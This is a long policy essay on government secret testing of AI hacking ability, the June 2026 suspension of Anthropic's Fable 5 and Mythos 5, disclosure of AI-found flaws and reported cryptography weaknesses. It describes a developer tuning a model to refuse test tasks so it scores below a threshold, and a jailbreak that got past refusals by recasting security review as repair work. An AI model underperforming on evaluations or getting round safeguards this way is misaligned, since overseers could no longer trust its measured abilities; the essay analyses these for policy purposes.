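The White House has not publicly explained why the benchmark must be secret, but there are some good reasons. A realistic hacking test might include software flaws that nobody has fixed, or techniques that the NSA uses itself. Publishing the test would reveal them to foreign hackers. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models, whose scores would then rise even if their hacking ability did not.

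A developer might also tune a model to the test. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100 and a new model solves 63. If the developer knows the tasks, it can train the model to refuse four of the 63, bringing the score down to 59 and avoiding a month's delay. Anyone who found a jailbreak could still use the underlying ability. Knowing only the threshold would help the developer much less, though it could try to build a similar test and train the model to score below 60 on that.

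This second argument assumes that the review is not fully voluntary, because a developer that is free to stay out has no need to cheat. To defend the benchmark's secrecy on these grounds, the White House has to concede that labs feel some pressure to take part.

The names of trusted partners may deserve protection too. A list of them would show thieves where to find an unreleased model, and a small utility is probably easier to break into than an AI lab. Critics could answer that the criteria for choosing partners reveal much less than the names do.

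The government could publish the terms of access, the criteria for partners and the kinds of ability it tests, and withhold the tasks, the names and perhaps the exact threshold. This is close to what the coalition asked for, and it resembles how exam boards publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret. The case for hiding the terms, criteria and kinds of ability is weak unless they contain something sensitive that no outsider has guessed. The government asserted in its October letter that they do, but did not demonstrate it.

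### "All" models, and Congress

The NSA wants more access than the order offers. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported. The order implies some of this broader access, because the agency cannot identify the covered models without also testing some that are not covered. Access to every closed model from every developer would go much further.

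The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has uses for a good hacking model besides testing it. The order calls for limits on how the government may "use" the models it receives. Those limits should be in the unpublished framework, so the public cannot check whether the NSA may use a lab's unreleased model for its own operations during the 30 days.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has a bill that would make the review mandatory. The bill would supply the legal authority that Just Security found missing. It would also make the complaints about secrecy more serious, because a developer could no longer refuse a test it was not allowed to see.

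The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, would put civilians in charge of overseeing the most advanced models. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Congress would also have to require the agency to publish, because a civilian agency can still stay silent, as CAISI has since June. Neither bill appeared to have become law by early December.

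## How missing information distorts estimates of risk

The NSA's secret benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, but the danger of releasing the model also depends on who would use it. The added risk of misuse is roughly the number of capable groups trying to cause a given harm, multiplied by how much the model raises each group's chance of success. Governments know more about the number of groups, while AI labs, which test the models, know more about how much a model would help them. Anyone who knows only one of these numbers has to guess the other, and a bad guess can make the estimate useless.

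### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 groups are trying to make a toxin in a given year, and a new model raises each group's chance of success by 3 percentage points. The model then adds 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 successes a year, or about six in a decade.

The lab has measured the rise correctly, but it sees few of the groups because most of them hide what they are doing or use other companies' models. It guesses that there are two groups and gets 0.06. The government has counted the groups correctly, but its experts have mostly worked with older models, so they guess a rise of half a point and get 0.1. If the lab and the government compared estimates and took the average, they would get 0.08. They might be reassured that their estimates were so close, but the true figure is more than seven times that average.

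The guesses can also be too high. Suppose there are only two groups, and the model raises their chances by half a point. The lab's staff have been reading alarming news stories and guess 20 groups, while the officials have been reading the lab's publicity and guess a rise of 3 points.

| | Many groups, helpful model | Few groups, unhelpful model |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 |
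| Lab's estimate | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 | 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 |
| Government's estimate | 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 |
| Average of the two estimates | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The average is 0.08 in both cases, although the true risk is 60 times higher in one than in the other. Averaging helps when one estimate is too high and the other too low, but here both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The lab and the government would get the right answer if they exchanged the numbers they know. But the number of groups may be secret, and officials can easily reveal it without stating it. If they tell the lab that their estimate is 0.1 and that they assumed a rise of half a point, the lab can divide 0.1 by 0.005 and get 20. The lab can also work out the number if it supplies its own figure of 3 points and officials reply with the correct answer of 0.6. If officials reply only that the risk is above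 0.5, the lab can work out only that there are at least 17 groups.

Real groups also differ. Suppose the model helps with only one step in making the toxin, and five of the 20 groups are stuck at that step. If it raises the chances of those five by 12 points each, the total is again 0.6. If all 20 are stuck at other steps, the model adds nothing, however well it does in the lab's tests. A helpful model might also lead new groups to try, so a count of groups made before its release could be too low.

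### A warning without its doubts

A real government's count of the groups may be less accurate than the one in the example, because intelligence can be wrong and doubts about a source can get lost on the way to the people who rely on it. A well-documented American failure of this kind involved an Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his claims to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let American intelligence officers question him. The agency sent out almost 100 reports based on his account.

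In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that American intelligence agencies had relied almost entirely on Curveball when they told policymakers in October 2002 that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. That autumn, a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. The warning did not reach Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, denied that anyone had told him about the warning. Searches after the invasion found no such laboratories, and the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004.

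Almost 100 reports look like a lot of evidence to a reader who does not know that they all came from one man. A warning from below a tear line could mislead a lab in the same way, because the agency would probably withhold any doubts about the source to avoid revealing details about them.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Economists have studied when people with private evidence choose to reveal it. Suppose every lab's model has a danger level from one to five, with all five equally common, and every lab wants officials to think its model is safe. Each lab can prove its level at no cost. If all of them stayed silent, officials would assume the average, which is three, so labs with a one or a two would speak up. Officials would then know that a silent lab had a three, four or five, and would assume four, so labs with a three would speak up as well. The same reasoning then applies to labs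 with a four. Only labs with a five have nothing to gain by speaking up, and officials can identify them by their silence.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. It requires that the audience can check the evidence, that revealing it costs nothing, and that the audience knows the other party has it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises what happens when those conditions fail. If disclosure is costly, those with the least favourable evidence keep quiet. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can also hide bad news if the audience cannot tell whether they know anything.

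An example with 100 labs illustrates Dye's point. Half have never tested their models, which have an average danger level of three, so these labs have no results to disclose. Of the 50 labs with results, the 30 whose models score one, two or three disclose them. The 20 whose models score four or five stay silent, as do the 50 untested labs. The average level among the silent labs is about 3.4, so a lab with a five looks much safer than it is. Officials cannot punish its silence without also punishing labs that have no results to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies the same pattern in several later disclosure models, in which full disclosure fails because people cannot prove that they lack evidence.

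Classification makes it hard for governments to show labs how strong their evidence of a threat is. An agency that wants a lab to take a threat seriously would normally show its best evidence, so the lab could assume that an agency with nothing to show had a weak case. But if the law may forbid the agency to share what it has, an agency that shows nothing could have strong evidence, weak evidence or none. An honest agency with excellent intelligence therefore cannot prove to the lab that it differs from a careless one hinting at secrets that don't exist.

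An agency that has evidence but may not share it differs from one that has no evidence. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, cover both situations with one model, in which only the holder of the information knows the cost of disclosing it. They find that people disclose more as this cost falls, and that full disclosure can sometimes occur even when some cost remains. That is encouraging for tear lines and faster clearances, which reduce the cost without removing it.

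Labs' silence is also ambiguous. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab has tested for a particular danger, and Hersman has pointed out that export-control law can make it risky for a lab to report what it finds. Test results also go out of date. In the model in *Information Divergence*, people pay to certify their information when it is fresh and stay silent when it is old enough. A lab that last ran a biological test two models ago might likewise prefer not to disclose when it ran the test.

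Evidence can also stay hidden if officials have too few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines audiences that must choose from a short list, as policymakers often do. Suppose officials can only allow or block a model, and they allow it if they expect a danger level of three or less. If every lab stays silent, officials expect a level of three and allow every model. Labs with safe models gain nothing by proving they are safe, and their silence lets a lab with a level-five model avoid being blocked by staying silent too.

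### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to judge the same danger within a day, and neither fully trusted the other's account of it. The dispute concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, not Mythos Preview, which it had offered to selected organisations in April. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two June releases share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, which has fewer, for defensive work.

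Agencies within the Commerce Department tested Fable before its release and approved the launch, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the following timeline for 12 June, in Eastern time:

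- **Early in the day:** Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model.
- **1 p.m.:** The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a source at the company.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic receives a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that bars it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence.
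- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lose access to Fable.

Protect Democracy describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the directive, but according to the source, the deadline came by phone, hours before the letter. The directive applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

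The government did not publish the letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that export-control law gave the letter a plausible legal basis. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing to a company. But the rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to extend them to such use, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

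### What each side knew and showed

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

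| Information | Who had it | Whether the other side had it on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's findings | Anthropic and the government | Both had them but disagreed about their importance |
| How other models did on the same tasks | Anthropic | Anthropic told officials the result but published details only on 30 June |
| The NSA's review of Amazon's findings | The government | No public sign that Anthropic saw it |
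| Suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos | The government | Anthropic says officials did not raise them in these talks |

Amazon has not published its report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with known flaws or flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the task as repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

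Anthropic's own tests support her. The company found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, so it raised the risk very little whether 20 groups or 2,000 were trying to attack.

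This is a strong argument about the flaws in Amazon's report, but it does not rule out a similar trick unlocking something worse. Anthropic itself thinks no model can be fully protected against jailbreaks. Anthropic also ran the comparison and chose the outside expert. More than 80 other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris notes that they had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures add little evidence about its contents.

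The government asked the NSA to review Amazon's findings, and officials concluded there was enough evidence to act, according to Digital Today. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. But the government has published no analysis to support this. The NSA may have seen a danger that Anthropic and Moussouris missed, or it may have confirmed only that the jailbreak worked, which nobody disputed.

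Officials may also have acted for a reason unrelated to the jailbreak. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The model Albergotti describes launched in April and was apparently Mythos Preview.

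The White House told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that a few weeks before the suspension, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing the threat. It is unclear whether Albergotti's source meant the same organisation.

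If officials were worried mainly about Chinese access, Anthropic's evidence about the jailbreak did not address their concern. A hostile group with direct access to Mythos would not need to get past Fable's safeguards, and its chance of success could rise much further. But the directive would not have stopped such a group from using the April model, since Anthropic said access to all its other models was unaffected. The suspicion of Chinese access is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's control over its customers than to withdraw Fable from the public.

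*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports a further reason from an administration official, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Proving that the jailbreak was minor would not have resolved that concern. Anthropic would have needed to know which government systems were vulnerable, and officials had good reason not to tell it.

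### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly blocks more routine coding requests. Moussouris had argued that no one could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, and she was right about this fix.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the export restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Possible explanations include the new classifier, stronger government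 defences and a wish to end the dispute.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the original letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published its view, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Kessler still has to explain why the government suspended a model whose safeguards its own testers rated so highly.

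The available evidence supports Anthropic's view that this jailbreak added little risk, but it does not show whether the government had good secret reasons to fear particular users. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". With a published standard, Anthropic would at least have known whether to argue about the jailbreak, its customers or the state of the government's defences, even if the government's reasons had stayed secret.

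### Reasons to exaggerate or play down a threat

Neither side in June was a neutral judge. A lab can gain by describing its model as dangerous, because the description also implies that the model is powerful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. It traces this suspicion to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over fears of disinformation. RUSI thinks labs have long included both people who sincerely fear their models and people who want to impress investors. It adds that giving the government early access can help a lab win contracts.

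Once a model is on sale, its developer has more reason to play down the danger. Nolan reports that Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Anthropic had stressed in April that Mythos was dangerous, then stressed in June that the jailbreak of Fable mattered little. Both claims could be true, because Fable had safeguards designed to block dangerous hacking requests, but both suited Anthropic's business. Officials who had heard the April warnings may have found the June reassurance hard to believe.

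Officials are more likely to take the blame for an attack they failed to stop than for a precaution that proved unnecessary, so they have a reason to err towards alarm. They can also use a threat to justify more power or money. Kessler was speaking at a budget hearing, and his bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, raised questions about whether objective security concerns lay behind the controls. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to that dispute.

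Officials also face pressure to play threats down. An agency that has approved a model would have to admit a mistake if it later found a serious flaw. The administration also wants American AI companies to succeed, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the industry. These pressures may explain why officials were so keen to settle the matter within weeks, but not why they acted so abruptly at the start.

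Amazon had the least obvious reason to exaggerate. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if Fable failed. That makes its warning more credible than a similar one from a rival. But Jassy reportedly told officials that he was worried about the most advanced models from every lab, and the government restricted only Anthropic's. Amazon's apparent sincerity is therefore better evidence that jailbreaks are a real problem than that Fable was unusually dangerous.

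Checking claims against a common scale makes exaggeration harder. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. But the scale would not measure how many groups are trying to attack, so a lab could score a jailbreak perfectly and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten.

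## Discoveries made by AI models and who is told first

The June dispute began when people found a way around a model's safeguards. AI models also make discoveries, such as a flaw in a widely used program or a weakness in an encryption method. An intelligence agency would probably classify such a finding by its own staff. But a lab's independent findings are unclassified, so the lab decides whom to tell and in what order.

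Before 2026, labs rarely had to decide whom to tell first about a software flaw their models had found. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first discovered an unknown flaw in 2024, and for most of 2025 such discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

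### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers customarily handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the program's maker privately and keeps the flaw secret while the maker writes a fix. The maker then releases the fix with a short notice, and the finder can publish the details. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if there is no fix, so that the maker can't put off the work indefinitely.

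Releasing a fix also exposes the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Users who are slow to update are then in more danger than before.

AI strains this custom because it finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose a lab sends 60 valid reports at once to a volunteer who maintains a small program and can fix two flaws a week. After 90 days, the volunteer has fixed about 26. If the lab publishes at its deadline, attackers learn about the 34 unfixed flaws. If it waits, another lab's model may find the same flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

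Anthropic gave some defenders early access to Mythos. The group included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with about 40 more organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits. Since these organisations' products run on so many computers, their fixes protect many people who never had access. But a private company chose the group, and a bank outside it had to wait for fixes while its larger rivals searched their own systems.

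A lab that withholds its findings can still prove later that it had them. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* describes a technique for this called a hash commitment. The lab runs its report through a mathematical function that turns any file into a short string of characters, then publishes the string. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the string, but once the lab releases the report, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the strings match. The lab should add random text to the report before running the function, so that outsiders can't identify a short report by testing guesses. The commitment proves that the report existed when the lab published the string, but readers can't judge whether the report was correct until they see it.

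### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A government agency that finds a flaw can disclose it or keep it secret and use it for spying. American officials weigh this choice in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

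An agency submits a new flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other participating agencies, which include the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA. They have five business days to object. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, a board of their representatives decides, by majority vote if necessary. When the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision each year.

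The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely someone else is to find it. AI could greatly change the last factor. To use invented rates, a flaw that rivals have a 5% chance of finding each year has an 86% chance of staying secret for three years. If the yearly chance of discovery is 50%, that falls to about 13%. Flaws that were worth keeping secret in 2017 may therefore not be worth keeping secret now, and a yearly review looks slow.

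The charter also exempts some flaws, including those covered by agreements with foreign or private partners. If a lab told an agency about a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, the flaw might never reach the board for a normal decision. The charter does not bind the lab, which could still tell the software's maker unless that agreement forbade it.

Few figures about the process are public. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had held back in earlier years and then reconsidered. The office did not know how many had been patched. According to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Congress's intelligence committees also receive the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number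 they excluded from review. Those figures are classified, so the public cannot tell whether 39 is nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction.

### An agency that defends and attacks

The NSA helps protect American networks and breaks into foreign ones, which often run the same commercial products. When a maker fixes a flaw in one of these products, American companies become safer, but the NSA may lose a way into a foreign ministry. The agency can count the intelligence it would lose but can't see the attacks a fix would prevent.

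In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. The tools exploited flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" these flaws, because President Obama had made disclosure the default in 2014. The group later released EternalBlue, a tool that attacked Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but in May 2017 criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry attack through computers without the fix, including many in British hospitals.

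A lab that reports a flaw to the NSA before anyone else may be giving the agency a way to break into systems until the flaw is fixed. The NSA would then have a reason to ask the lab to delay telling others, and the lab could not tell whether the delay was for defence or for spying. Telling the software's maker on the same day would mostly solve this, because the maker could start on a fix without the NSA's agreement. Britain has a similar conflict because its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

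### GOLD EAGLE and the PHP leak

A lab with thousands of findings would struggle to negotiate over each one separately. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for such findings dates from July 2026. A clearinghouse can combine reports from many finders. If three labs' models find the same flaw, the product's maker needs to hear about it only once, and someone who can see all the reports can decide which flaws are most urgent. However, a store of unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for thieves.

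GOLD EAGLE's organisers have reportedly scaled it back since then. It also depends on liability protection. A company that shares details of a flaw in another firm's product could be sued if they leak, and a company that reports a flaw in its own product creates evidence that it knew about the flaw. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law offers some protection while it remains in force.

Events in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers, who released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

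Word had already leaked, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. So the leak seems to have done more harm through precautions than through break-ins, at least in the first few days.

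Warning more organisations in advance lets more of them prepare, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation told about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. For a flaw in a language as common as PHP, 200 is a small number of organisations to warn. The 1% is invented, and the calculation treats the organisations as independent, but it shows why a secret is hard to keep in a large group even when each member is fairly trustworthy.

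### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A flaw in encryption is harder to fix than a flaw in a program. When a browser connects to a bank, the two usually agree on a secret key using a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. The most common systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. If someone finds a weakness in the mathematics, it affects every product that uses it, and no single company can issue a fix.

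Engineers were already replacing both systems because a large quantum computer could break them. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the American transition.

AI labs had published some of their work in this field. In July, researchers using Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both findings and reported that neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published work on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. NIST (2026), which sets those standards, assessed the research and remained confident in the standards.

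On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the operators of national security systems, which include the most sensitive government networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, and that these discoveries combined with quantum computing were "a significant threat". The same day the NSA (2026), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a calmer joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

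Many readers confused the private discoveries with Anthropic's published paper. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That fairly described the public evidence on the morning of 3 December.

Later that day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that there had been a new and valid discovery concerning algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

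On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published their own statement. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months", promptly reported them to the US government, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both labs aimed to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

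The labs did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew of the weaknesses before its public warning. During that time it could have been preparing defences, reading foreign messages or both.

### How a cipher can be broken and still safe

The warnings were less contradictory than they looked. The best published attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. But a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. If someone then improved the attack to 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would need about 20 minutes.

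The amount of resources the new attacks require is secret. If it is still far too large for the attacks to be practical, officials could honestly say that there is no immediate threat and also tell everyone to hurry, because improved attacks may follow.

Some information needs protection for longer than the migration to new encryption will take. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The new encryption will not protect any messages they have already collected.

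### What outsiders can check

Outsiders soon began working out the secret from the government's advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods on the list and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He considered RSA a possible stopgap. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects these and other reactions.

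Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Valsorda's guess and Schneier's tip support the same conclusion, but neither confirms it.

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | Very little; they have the word of the two labs and of American and British agencies |
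| Post-quantum standards are unaffected | They can study the standards, but cannot try the secret methods on them |
| There is no immediate threat | Nothing, without knowing what the attacks cost to run |
| The labs told the government promptly | Nothing, because the dates are secret |
| The labs will finish migrating by mid-2027 | They can see which encryption the labs' public websites use, but not what runs inside |

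Labs could sometimes prove more without revealing how an attack works. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys. The improvement on AES was harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

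For an elliptic curve, a cryptographer could generate a new key pair and publish the public key, and the lab could reply with the private key. A correct reply would prove that the lab could break the curve without revealing how. This works only if the attack is practical to carry out. If it is not, the lab could perhaps break a smaller curve faster than any published method allows. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not include a hash commitment in their statement, although one would have let historians check later who knew what in December 2026.

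Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than any other American organisation, and its codebreaking successes are among its best-kept secrets. He argues that if it found the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use, it could have spared the country a rushed and expensive migration by disclosing them. He has no evidence that it did find them earlier. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was new is some evidence that it didn't, but he might not know everything the NSA knows.

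The equities process may not have covered such a finding anyway, since Soghoian thinks it probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter refers to flaws in "information systems and technologies", and officials could argue that a theorem is neither. The most damaging kind of flaw would then fall outside the review that the government applies to ordinary router bugs.

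### Was it right to withhold the details?

Withholding the name of a vulnerable algorithm usually hurts defenders, who can't fix a problem they can't identify. Here it hurts them less, because the remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography whichever algorithm is weak. The name would also help attackers know where to look. Even the news that an attack exists encourages people to search for one, so the labs had good reason to say as little as possible while their own systems were still exposed.

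But a hospital or a bank with hundreds of systems cannot replace everything at once. If only 256-bit curves are weak, it should first replace the systems that use them and leave its RSA systems until later. If it doesn't know which encryption is weak, it may spend its first year on the wrong machines. Soghoian fears something like the rush to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning. Hurried changes to networks also cause outages.

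The secret may also not last. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within a few months. They did not say whether they had found the same ones, but if they had, a third lab could probably find them too. The labs point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest in the first weeks and gets weaker as other models improve. A published date for revealing the affected algorithms would help defenders plan, much as the 90-day deadline does for ordinary flaws.

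The labs appear to have stayed silent by choice, not because the law required it. But Anthropic had lost two models to a government order less than six months earlier, so the government's advice about what to publish must have had some influence.

### What allies learn

Britain heard about the discovery through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members share a lot of signals intelligence, but the country that supplies a secret normally decides who else may have it. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA".

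So the NCSC may know which algorithms are weak but not be free to tell British banks. Its timetable still gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, although Whitehouse insisted the date was not optional. He said about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. That may be one reason the NCSC saw no need to change the timetable. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

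Britain's confirmation adds some credibility, because the NCSC has cryptographers who could check the result. But Whitehouse did not describe any British tests, so Britain may be relying on the same American evidence. A mathematical result is easier to check than Curveball's story about Iraq, provided the recipients get the mathematics and not just a summary.

Germany, France and Japan use the same encryption and do not belong to the Five Eyes. In their statement, the labs name only the US government as a recipient of their reports.

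### Which government tests a model first

In September 2026 the White House asked AI labs to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI did. The December findings illustrate why American officials might want to go first. If an unreleased model can find weaknesses in encryption used worldwide, access to it is as valuable as many classified secrets, and the NSA would want to know about that ability before any foreign government's staff began experimenting with it. The June directive against Anthropic had gone further for a time, since its ban on access by foreign nationals, as written, covered British officials.

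UK AISI could lose its most useful weeks of testing by going second. If American officials take the full 30 days that the June order allows, and British testers start only after that, the lab must either delay its launch or let them finish testing after the public has the model, when any problem they find is much harder to fix.

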